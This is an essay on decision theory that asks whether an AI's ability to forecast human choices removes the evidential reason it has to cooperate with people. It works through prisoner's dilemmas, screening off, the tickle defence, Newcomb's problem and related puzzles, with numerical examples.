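# Does an AI's ability to predict humans remove the evidence its own choices give about theirs?

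## The question, and the ideas needed to state it

Evidential cooperation is the idea that an agent can have a reason to help others because its own helping is evidence that they will help too. The agents need not communicate or ever meet again. The idea depends on their reasoning alike, so that when one reaches a conclusion, the others have probably reached it too. If an AI reasons somewhat as people do, it could cooperate with them partly because its cooperation is evidence that they cooperate.

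But an AI may also be good at predicting people. If it already knows what a certain person will do, it learns nothing more about her from its own choice, and it loses this particular reason to cooperate with her. Oesterheld raised the same worry about human players in 2017, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, with the motto "lack of knowledge is evidential power". People with a decent model of human psychology can quickly guess what the others in such a game will do, and after that they learn little more from their own choice.

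The argument is less conclusive than it looks in this short form, because it depends on what exactly the AI knows and when it learns it.

### The dilemma between similar players

The usual setting is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, once and separately, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

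In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma that he mailed to twenty friends in 1983. Each friend chose a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got 3 dollars each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would earn 57 dollars if everyone cooperated and 19 if everyone defected. One of the friends, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, then defected, reasoning that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

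Hofstadter thought this missed something. Two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning leads to an answer to the dilemma, all the players who rely on reasoning will reach it. They will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each of them does better if all cooperate. He called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

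The argument requires that all the players rely on reasoning alone and that reasoning single out one answer. Hofstadter's friends did not meet both conditions. Of the first seven replies he reports, five were D and two were C, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. In practice, then, a player's choice indicates what the others will choose only to some degree, usually well short of certainty.

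Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a numerical example. You and a partner can each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other gets eight years. You care only about your own sentence, and you are 80% confident that your partner will choose whatever you choose. If you confess, you should expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. If you stay silent, you should expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years.

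The two main theories of rational choice disagree about whether those two sums should guide your choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Staying silent is better news, so an EDT agent stays silent. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Your choice has no effect on your partner's, and confessing saves you three years if she confesses and one if she stays silent. So a CDT agent confesses, however similar the partner is.

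The chapter's argument for the causal side was made for a different puzzle but also applies to this one. A friend who wants the best for you and has seen your partner's choice would advise you to confess, whatever that choice was. You already know what she would say, so, the argument goes, you should confess now. The argument for the evidential side is that evidential reasoners do better against each other than causal reasoners do. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two players who reason in the same way and get a million dollars each if both cooperate, or a thousand each if both defect. Two CDT agents get a thousand each, while two EDT agents get a million each. A defender of CDT can answer that the CDT agent's partner was going to defect anyway, so the million was never available. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that decades of debate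 over such problems have produced no consensus.

The friend in that argument knows the partner's choice. If she told you what it was, you would confess even if you followed EDT, because your silence could no longer give you evidence about it. An AI that predicts people well enough is in the same position as someone the friend has told.

### Screening off

Probability theory has a name for what the friend's report does. When the mercury in a barometer drops, a storm often follows, although barometers have no influence on the weather. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped gains nothing by looking at the barometer as well: if the instrument is broken and the mercury stays put, a storm is exactly as likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses this example to explain the philosopher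 Hans Reichenbach's term "screening off". Information K screens off A from B when, once K is known, learning A no longer changes the probability of B:

P(B given A and K) = P(B given K)

Another of the encyclopedia's examples, a touring theatre company, shows how large the change can be. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, and one night in ten the food is bad. Bad food gives each of them an 80% chance of falling ill, and on other nights the chance is 10%. Over all nights, the leading man is ill 17% of the time, but on nights when the leading lady is ill the figure is 43%, so her illness is evidence about his. This correlation disappears for a stage manager who knows whether the food was bad. If it was bad, the leading man's chance of being ill is 80% whether or not the leading lady is ill, and if it was fine, his chance is 10% either way.

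In both examples K is a common cause. K can also be B itself, or a reliable report of B. A manager who has just seen the leading man on his feet learns nothing more about his health by asking after the leading lady. K can also be a fact about oneself. The tickle defence relies on this when it holds that an agent who knows her own desires and beliefs gets no further evidence about their hidden causes from acting on them.

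Knowing only some of the common causes of two events often leaves some correlation between them. If the events have two separate common causes, someone who knows about only one should still expect them to go together because of the other. An AI that knows a lot about why people cooperate may therefore still get some evidence about their choices from its own, as long as it shares some reasoning with them that it has not yet taken into account.

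In the argument about AI, A means that the AI cooperates, B means that the human cooperates, and K is whatever the AI knows about the human. The probabilities have to be the AI's own. Oesterheld points out that it makes sense to call decisions correlated only if probabilities are degrees of belief. If two similar agents made the same decision every time, their choices would have no statistical correlation, because neither choice would ever vary. So one choice can be evidence about the other for an ignorant observer but not for a well-informed one.

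### A game with numbers

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* uses a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each side can cooperate by paying 1 to give the other 3, or defect by keeping the money.

| | The other pays | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| I pay | 2 | −1 |
| I keep | 3 | 0 |

The entries are my winnings, and the other side's winnings are the mirror image. Keeping the money wins me 1 more in either column, so a CDT agent keeps it.

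An EDT agent needs two probabilities, P(the other pays given that I pay) and P(the other pays given that I keep). The expected value of paying is 3 times the first, minus 1. The expected value of keeping is 3 times the second. Paying is therefore better when 3 times the difference between the two probabilities exceeds 1. Finnveden writes d for this difference, and evidential influence is a fair name for it:

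d = P(the other cooperates given that I cooperate) − P(the other cooperates given that I defect)

EDT recommends cooperating when 3d > 1, which means d must exceed 1/3. More generally, if cooperating means giving up c so that the other side gains b, d must exceed c/b.

d measures how much evidence my choice gives about the other player's choice, not how cooperative the other player is. If the other player will pay with probability 0.95 whatever I do, d is 0, and an EDT agent keeps the money because it expects 2.85 from keeping and 1.85 from paying. If the other player pays with probability 0.4 when I pay and never when I keep, d is 0.4, and the EDT agent pays, for an expected gain of 0.2. So evidence that humans are cooperative does not by itself give an EDT agent a reason to cooperate with them.

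Where might a positive d come from? In the simplest model, the two choices come from the same reasoning with probability s, and then they match. Otherwise they have nothing to do with each other, and the other player is as likely to cooperate as not, like Hofstadter's friend with the coin. This gives

P(the other cooperates given that I cooperate) = s + (1 − s)/2

P(the other cooperates given that I defect) = (1 − s)/2

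and subtracting the second line from the first leaves d = s. An EDT agent cooperates when it puts the chance of shared reasoning above one third.

s is lower than the chance that the two choices match, because independent players also match half the time. The partner who is 80% likely to choose as you do has an s of 0.6. In the pay-1-give-3 game, cooperating with this partner has an expected value of 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, compared with 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for defecting.

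The result does not depend on the coin. If the other player, when not sharing my reasoning, cooperates with some other fixed probability, that probability appears in both lines and cancels. The result would change if the other player's choice varied with mine even then. Both assumptions occur in practice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar their co-player in a prisoner's dilemma was, as a percentage, and read the models' reasoning. Models that treated the percentage as the chance of a matching choice mostly assumed that the co-player would otherwise defect, which again gives d = s. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did. In that case d = 2s − 1, and the similarity needed for cooperation in the pay-1-give-3 game doubles from one third to two thirds.

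Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium based on this kind of reasoning. In a standard Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In their version, a player considering a change assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is Nash's definition, and at b = 1 the players are in effect copies. In the pay-1-give-3 game, a player who leaves mutual defection expects to gain 3b − 1, so mutual defection is no longer stable once b exceeds one third, the same threshold as before.

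None of this settles what s is between an AI and a human. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* introduces the proposal that agents across a very large universe should benefit one another's values on evidential grounds. It starts with an exact copy of oneself, moves to a near-copy in different-coloured shoes, and then to agents who differ in ways that matter more. The influence weakens as these differences grow. It also varies by decision, even between the same two agents. An AI might weigh a question of fairness much as people do but plan a chess game quite differently, so there is no single d between AI and humanity.

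### Similarity and prediction

In the model above, d is positive because the players think alike. It can also be positive between players who think nothing alike, if one of them is trying to predict the other. Finnveden distinguishes these two cases. In the first, I might cooperate because you are similar to me, so my cooperating makes me think you are more likely to cooperate too. This correlation is a similarity link. In the second, I might cooperate because I believe you are predicting my choice and will cooperate if you expect me to. This correlation is a prediction link. Finnveden sets prediction links aside by assumption for most of his essay, and he warns that his results probably need many more caveats without that assumption.

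The best-known prediction link is in Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an agent who can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a thousand dollars. A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has put a million dollars in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Taking only the opaque box is excellent evidence that the million is there, even if the predictor is nothing like the agent, so an EDT agent takes only that box.

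MacDermott and colleagues think such situations will be more common for AI systems than for people, because other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI's code and weights. Duplication creates similarity links, mostly with other AIs, while inspection creates prediction links and can in principle be done by humans.

A human who forecasts the AI's choice and acts on the forecast creates a new link between her choice and the AI's. But if the AI forecasts her choice, it gains information that may screen off any links between the two, so that its own choice gives it no further evidence about hers. "Prediction undermines cooperation" is a claim about the AI's forecast only.

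### What an AI that predicts humans might know

The AI's side of this needs dividing further, because "able to predict humans" can describe quite different states of knowledge.

An AI might have a forecast of an individual choice, such as that a particular woman will pay in a particular game. The forecast's accuracy, r, is the probability that it is right. Hofstadter made such forecasts about two of his friends, the married couple Dorothy and Peter Denning. He expected her to cooperate and him to defect, and he was wrong about both.

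Knowing how common a choice is in a population differs from knowing what a particular person will choose. Hofstadter had five defectors and two cooperators on his list when he asked whether one could extrapolate to about fourteen defectors and six cooperators among all twenty people. Someone could get those totals right without having any idea which fourteen would defect. Similarly, an AI might know that 30% of people pay in a certain game but be quite unsure whether the person it is playing with will pay.

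An AI might also know the rule a person follows, for instance that she pays if and only if she expects the AI to pay. The AI can't predict what she will do from this rule alone, since that depends on what she expects. But it does know that a prediction link exists, which is closer to a reason for cooperating than to a reason against.

People also sometimes say an AI can predict humans when they mean it could find out any of these things later by running a forecast. Screening off depends on the information an agent has when it chooses, so an AI that has not yet run the forecast can still treat its choice as evidence about human choices. It may also have to choose whether to run the forecast.

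### Who should care

This matters only for an agent that gives some weight to evidential reasoning, or to something that works like it. A CDT agent does not treat its own choice as evidence that humans will cooperate, so a forecast has no such evidence to screen off. It defects in the one-shot game with or without a forecast. If it cooperates with humans, it does so for other reasons, such as how they will treat it afterwards, and a better forecast of humans need not weaken those reasons.

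The question also matters for functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if deciding what every instance of its decision procedure does. Like EDT, this theory recommends cooperating with a twin, as Heighn explains, because both players are computing the same thing, like two calculators given the same sum. MacDermott and colleagues add that, unlike EDT, it does not condition on what the agent has observed, so a forecast need not change its recommendations in the same way.

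The experiment by Kundu and colleagues suggests that many current language models respond to similarity. Of the nine they tested, six defected at 0% similarity and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%, and tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control. Kundu and colleagues also cite 2026 evaluations by the AI company Anthropic, in which more capable models held attitudes more favourable to EDT. The models' behaviour is only limited evidence about their decision theory, because each data point rests on ten samples and three of the models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

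## The smoker who already knows her own urge

The idea that knowledge can cancel the evidence one's own choice gives predates the question about AI. Defenders of EDT developed it in the early 1980s to deal with an awkward case about smoking.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking, and 99% of those with it get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of other people. Smokers therefore die of cancer far more often than non-smokers, although nobody would live longer by quitting. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke, but an EDT agent will abstain because her smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion.

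Abstaining looks like a mistake. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal decision theory* (1981) that cases like this show that a theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions. Without them, he wrote, the theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news.

### The case with numbers

Real smoking does cause cancer, which makes the story hard to think about clearly, so *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) uses chewing gum instead. In its version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum protects them a little, because the saliva it produces can kill the bacteria responsible. The death rates are as follows.

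| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows, so a CDT agent chews. What an EDT agent does depends on how common the gene is among people who chew and people who don't. Suppose that 90% of chewers carry it and 10% of everyone else. Then an agent who knows nothing more about herself gets these risks of death:

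If she chews: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% ≈ 81%

If she abstains: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% ≈ 20%

She abstains, and gives up the protection.

Now suppose the gene works by giving people an urge to chew, and she has noticed that she has the urge. Of the people with this urge, 90% carry the gene, and those who give in to it are no more likely to carry it than those who resist. Her probability of having the gene is now 90% whatever she does:

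If she chews: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% ≈ 81%

If she abstains: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% ≈ 90%

So she chews. She is still following EDT, which chooses the act that would be the best news. Her urge is already evidence that she has the gene, and abstaining wouldn't change that. If she had noticed that she had no urge, she would put the probability of the gene at 10% whether or not she chewed. Her risk would then be about 16% if she chewed and 20% if she abstained, so she would still chew.

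This is the simplest form of the tickle defence, with the urge as the tickle. The defence can work even if the urge doesn't contain all the evidence. Suppose resisting the urge is still mild evidence that she lacks the gene, so her probability of having it is 90% if she chews and somewhat lower if she abstains. With these death rates, EDT still recommends chewing as long as the lower figure is above about 79%. Below that, the act itself provides enough evidence that EDT once again recommends abstaining.

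### Eells's argument

Many causes of our choices don't come with an urge we can feel. But the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge plays the same role as a felt urge. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the argument in formulas.

Let C be the common cause (here the gene), A the act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so C can influence what she does only by influencing them. Given T, it makes no further difference to her act whether C is present:

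P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not C)

The agent knows her own beliefs and desires, so she is already certain of T. For her, this becomes

P(A given C) = P(A given not C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways. If C is no evidence about A, then A is no evidence about C:

P(C given A) = P(C given not A)

Now take any state of the world S that is connected with her act only through C. Her act is no evidence about S either:

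P(S given A and T) = P(S given T)

This is the definition of screening off, with T in place of K. EDT now uses the same probabilities of S for both acts, as CDT does anyway, so the two theories agree. Eells called T a "metatickle".

The claim that C works only through beliefs and desires needs the most care, because a cause could also change how the agent gets from them to a decision. Eells assumed that the agent can ignore this because she thinks her training, and whatever else made her rational, will outweigh any such influence. That is reasonable for a gene that gives people a taste for gum, but much less so for two players who reason alike, because the reasoning itself is largely what connects their choices. Each could know exactly what she believes and wants and still not know, until she has finished thinking, what people who think as she does conclude.

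Eells had a further version for agents who can't observe their own motives. As Yudkowsky explains, such an agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, and then reconsiders. In the gum case, suppose she first leans towards abstaining, which lowers her probability of having the gene to 10%. Chewing is still safer at 10%, so she changes her mind. Leaning towards chewing raises the probability to 90%, but chewing is still safer, so she sticks with it. Yudkowsky points out that this process isn't guaranteed to settle on a decision.

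### Deciding first and acting afterwards

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* developed the modern form of EDT, gave a similar defence without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation. By then she knows what she has decided, so carrying out the decision tells her almost nothing new.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, applies Jeffrey's idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners get four years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each is nearly sure that the other will choose as he does. So before deciding, each expects about one year from silence and about four from confessing, and EDT recommends silence.

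Suppose he has decided to stay silent. He is then nearly sure that the other prisoner will stay silent too. If what he actually does gives him no further evidence about the other's choice, he would do better to confess and go free. Suppose instead that he has decided to confess. He then expects the other to confess, and switching to silence would get him ten years in prison instead of four. Only the decision to confess still looks best once he has made it. Jeffrey called such decisions ratifiable and proposed that agents should make them.

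If this is right, evidential cooperation has a problem even without prediction, because an agent's knowledge of its own decision would be enough to screen off its partner's choice. An evidential cooperator can reply that she is choosing which decision to make, and that deciding to stay silent is still better news than deciding to confess. Once she has decided, she may wish she could confess without having been the sort of person who decides to, but she never had that option.

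Jeffrey himself gave up the rule by 1983, for a different reason. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had suggested that whatever stopped one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. In that case, even after a prisoner has decided, whether he carries out his decision is still evidence about what the other will do, and silence becomes the ratifiable choice. Sobel finds this far-fetched for people, since a stroke or a passing truck is unlikely to interfere with both prisoners in the same way. It is easier to imagine for two copies of one computer program, which could share a fault.

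### Why the same reasoning takes both boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the million is there with probability 90% if she takes one box and 10% if she takes both. Taking one box then has an expected value of 900,000 dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 101,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both because the million is already there or not, and the second box adds a thousand either way.

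Eells's argument applies here almost unchanged. The predictor must have relied on some factor in the agent that also shapes her choice. If this factor works through her beliefs and desires, and she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the million is there. If she now puts the probability of the million at q whichever she chooses, one box is worth 1,000,000q to her and two boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she takes both.

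Eells accepted that the tickle defence leads to taking both boxes. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists at the time thought this was the right choice, so it counted in the defence's favour. He would prefer a theory that recommends chewing the gum but taking only one box, because an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would also treat the two cases differently if she could commit in advance. She would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since that wouldn't change her genes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the predictor having a model of the agent's decision, which the lesion lacks. The tickle defence treats the link between prediction and decision as if it were another hidden cause.

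Screening off doesn't have to be complete to change what EDT recommends, and how complete it must be depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, EDT recommends cooperating when the evidential influence d exceeds c/b, the cost divided by the gain. Khan derives a condition of the same form for Newcomb's problem, where d is the probability of the million given one box, minus its probability given two. With a cost of a thousand and a gain of a million, EDT recommends one box as long as d exceeds 0.001, so self-knowledge has to remove nearly all of the correlation before an EDT agent takes both. In the pay-1-give-3 game the threshold is one third. An agent whose self-knowledge reduces d from 0.8 to 0.1 in both situations would therefore stop cooperating but still take one box. Imperfect self-knowledge is much more likely to end cooperation when the cost of cooperating is large relative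 to the gain.

### Can deliberation get her there?

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that a rational agent ends up knowing her own mind. Brian Skyrms modeled how she might get that knowledge, and in his model she can get stuck before she has it.

As Huttegger describes it, the agent starts with some probability that she will take both boxes, and this probability shifts towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. As she becomes surer of either act, she knows herself better and d shrinks. If she starts out undecided, d is large, so one box looks better and she leans that way. This shrinks d until it reaches 0.001, where the two acts have equal expected value and she stops. Suppose d is 0.8 when she is evenly divided and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is her probability of taking both boxes. She then stops when p is about 0.03%. Skyrms wrote that such an agent is almost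 sure that one box is right "but never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". But an agent who starts out nearly certain that she will take both boxes ends up certain of it.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms was wrong to tie self-knowledge to certainty about the act. An agent might know her beliefs and desires perfectly and still be undecided. In Huttegger's model, d shrinks as she deliberates, however sure she is of what she will do. If the two acts tie while d is still above zero, she keeps examining her attitudes, d falls further, and taking both boxes becomes the better act. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, but she always comes to favour taking both.

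This improves on Skyrms's model, since there is no obvious reason to stop thinking just because two options tie. But Huttegger's result assumes that thinking shrinks d towards zero, removing the correlation. The model doesn't establish that this happens, and Huttegger agrees that sometimes it won't. If the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can learn by introspection, some of the evidence stays out of her reach. Huttegger says that such an agent does not regard herself as acting with "integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. He considers this a peculiar position. It may be less peculiar for a human whose brain has been scanned, or for an AI whose developers can inspect its weights when it can't.

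### Agents who don't know themselves

In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to judge how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act. The gum chewer who can't tell whether she has the urge is such a person, and under EDT she should still abstain.

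Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice makes demands that real people fail to meet. CDT requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may be just as hard. He thinks any comparison of the theories should consider each at its best. He also quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that it is unclear how someone could act on beliefs she had no access to, though the access need not be conscious.

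The smoking case has a problem that weakens it as evidence against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, agree with Eells that the case is contrived, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. They add that the statistics don't fit her, because nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents facing this choice, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated. The correlation must come from people who decide in some other way, and she must be unaware that she differs from them. They recommend that philosophers drop the case.

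That second complaint also applies to cooperation. If people who cooperate out of habit tend to meet other cooperators, this is poor evidence about whether an agent will meet cooperators when it cooperates because of an argument about correlation. The relevant correlation is among agents who choose for the same reasons as that agent.

### When neither act is always better

In the gum case and in Newcomb's problem, one act is better whatever the facts are. Once the act carries no evidence, the right choice no longer depends on how likely the gene or the million is. Sobel objects that in many other decisions the better act depends on the facts, and that in these cases the tickle defence can remove the evidence and still lead to a bad choice.

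His example is set in a cinema. You would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the stall has sold out, and going for nothing would be very annoying. You also believe that the cinema flashes the word POPCORN on the screen, too fast for you to notice, when and only when there is some left. You are suggestible, so you will almost certainly go if the word is flashing and stay in your seat if it isn't. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn.

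Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. You think popcorn is 5% likely, but 95% likely given that you go. EDT values going at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so you lean towards going. If you then follow Eells's procedure and treat that leaning as evidence, your probability that there is popcorn rises to 95%, whether or not you get up, and going still looks best. Your act no longer gives you evidence about the popcorn, just as Eells said, but you have become confident that there is some for no good reason. At your original 5%, going is worth −9.

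A defender of Eells could reply that you have misread your own leaning. You know it came from an expected-value calculation, so it isn't a sign that anything flashed on the screen. If you leave your probability at 5%, you stay in your seat. This seems right to me, but it requires an agent to know where her inclinations come from as well as what they are.

Khan makes a related objection to Huttegger's model, using an old puzzle called Death in Damascus. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, who announces that he is coming for her tomorrow. He will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing subtracts 1. Under CDT she goes back and forth, because as soon as she expects to be in one city, the other looks safer. Versions of CDT that model her deliberation settle on fleeing with probability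 0.474.

Huttegger's model gives no such settled answer. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so staying is better when x + y is above 0.9 and fleeing is better when it is below. Deliberation brings x and y together. If they move at the same speed, their sum never changes, so her starting point determines what she does. She stays if she starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, but flees if she starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.80. Other ways of bringing x and y together could lead her to 0.474, but they need assumptions that Khan finds forced.

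Neither objection applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so an agent who has lost all evidential influence defects whether she is optimistic or pessimistic about her partner. The two acts tie at a certain value of d, the difference between two probabilities, so bringing those probabilities together always moves d past that value, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

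### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares give a case in which complete self-knowledge doesn't help an EDT agent. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and highly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for 1,000 dollars. The predictor sends the letter only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't.

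Once the letter arrives, she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. Paying is much better news, so an EDT agent pays. The case is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two", although the LessWrong page on the *termite dilemma* records Yudkowsky's objection that this isn't blackmail in the normal sense.

Paying does not affect whether a house has termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them, whether or not the owner would pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, and loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only when her house has termites, and loses $10,000 on average. The owner who would pay therefore loses $990 more on average.

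The tickle defence doesn't apply here, because no hidden cause produces both termites and a willingness to pay. The two were unrelated until the letter created a correlation between them. Similarly, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who learns that exactly one landed heads can work out either from the other. Even if the owner knows all her beliefs and desires and is nearly certain that she will pay, she still compares paying with refusing, and given the letter, refusing means she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say she can escape this reasoning only if she is completely certain beforehand that she won't pay.

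So learning more can make an agent's choices either weaker or stronger evidence. Knowing a common cause of the act and the fact in question removes the correlation it produces, but knowing something that depends on both can create a correlation. An AI that learns about humans could in principle learn either kind of thing.

### Everyday cases

*Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of a collection of essays, gives two possible examples of such cases outside philosophy. Someone who goes out to vote gets evidence that like-minded people are voting too, although her own vote will almost certainly make no difference. A Calvinist who resists a temptation gets evidence that God has chosen her for heaven, although God settled that long ago.

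José Luis Bermúdez, one of the contributors, accepts that people face such choices but denies that EDT and CDT disagree about them. He argues that in realistic cases an agent can collect all the readily available information before she chooses, so her choice adds nothing to it. Gallow notes that this is close to the tickle defence. The voter already knows how strongly she feels about the election, and can infer from this how others like her feel. When she sets off for the polling station, she learns only what that inference left out.

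Some supposed examples involve ordinary causation. A job candidate may think boldness in an interview is a sign of the confidence that impresses employers. She already knows how confident she is, so she learns little from acting boldly. Resolving beforehand to be bold may well improve her manner and impress the interviewer, but a CDT agent would resolve to be bold for the same reason.

Bermúdez's claim is plausible for most everyday choices, where people know roughly what motivates them and the remaining correlation is slight. It is less secure when the prize is much larger than the cost. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right only 60% of the time, which gives a d of 0.2, but a d of just over 0.001 would be enough because the prize is so large. Readily available information would therefore have to remove almost all of the correlation for Bermúdez's claim to hold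 there.

### From the urge to the forecast

An AI that has forecast a human's choice is in a simpler position than the gum chewer. Her urge is a fact about herself, and knowing it blocks the path from her act back to the gene and on to the disease, so her act gives her no further evidence about the disease. The AI's forecast is directly about the human's choice. Both are cases of screening off, but the reasons for believing that it happens are different.

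The tickle defence assumes that the agent knows everything in herself through which the common cause works. Most objections to the defence target that assumption, which is especially doubtful when two choices are connected by similar reasoning. The argument from a forecast doesn't need it. If an AI already knows that a particular woman will pay, its own choice gives it no further evidence about hers, however alike they are and however well it understands its own motives. Even someone who rejects the tickle defence and takes one box in Newcomb's problem has to admit that seeing the million in the box would change what EDT recommends.

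One has to defend instead the claim that the AI has the forecast when it chooses, and that the forecast is accurate enough. How the forecast goes wrong also matters. If the AI's own choice is still a clue to whether the forecast is mistaken, the choice keeps some evidential influence, and whether that is enough depends on the same threshold of c/b.

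## A player who is told what the others will choose

Once an agent has a forecast of what others will choose, the amount of evidence its own choice still gives about theirs depends partly on how good the forecast is. Oesterheld considers a nearly perfect forecast.

His donation game is a simplified form of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people get the same letter and reply with C to cooperate or D to defect. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen players 2 dollars, and sending D gives the sender 5 dollars. The players learn from the letter that they all think in similar ways about odd problems like this one, and each cares only about her own winnings.

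If everyone sends C, each player gets 19 × 2 = 38 dollars, and if everyone sends D, each gets 5. A lone defector gets 43 dollars and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others send, a player gets 5 dollars more by sending D than by sending C, so a CDT agent sends D.

Each additional player who cooperates is worth 2 dollars to an EDT agent, so sending C is better if it raises the number of other cooperators she expects by more than 2.5. If her choice has an evidential influence of d on each of the nineteen others, that number rises by 19d, so d only has to exceed about 0.13. Oesterheld doesn't calculate this threshold, but it follows from his payoffs.

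### The devious postal worker

In Oesterheld's story, you have written a big C on a postcard and taken it to the post office, where a postal worker recognises the game from the address. The staff have handled the replies for years and used to bet on them. They became almost perfect at predicting what people would send, including people who had never played before. When betting got boring, they began telling each player what the others would choose. This changed how people played and made the predictions less accurate for a while, but the staff adjusted their methods and are now practically flawless again. The postal worker is highly confident that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect, and hands back your postcard with a pen.

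If you believe the postal worker, you expect 2 dollars from sending C and 7 from sending D. Your choice might still be evidence about the others, but Oesterheld argues that there is hardly any left:

E(number of other cooperators given that I cooperate and the forecast is n defectors)

≈ E(number of other cooperators given that I defect and the forecast is n defectors)

E stands for the expected number. With these payoffs, you should switch to defecting if the two sides differ by less than 2.5 players, even if they aren't equal.

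The approximation assumes, as Oesterheld states, that the forecast is far more reliable evidence about the others' choices than your own choice is. It also applies when the news is good. If the postal worker had convinced you that all nineteen would cooperate, you would expect 38 dollars from cooperating and 43 from defecting.

Afterwards, you might realise that the other players heard similar forecasts and drew the same conclusion. Nineteen people end up with 7 dollars each and one with nothing, when everyone could have had 38. Any one player benefits from knowing what the others will do, but Oesterheld points out that the information harms the group when every player gets it. His motto about evidential power refines Paul Almond's phrase "lack of knowledge is power", from a 2010 essay on EDT. A player who knows less gets more evidence about the others from her own choice, though no more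 control over them.

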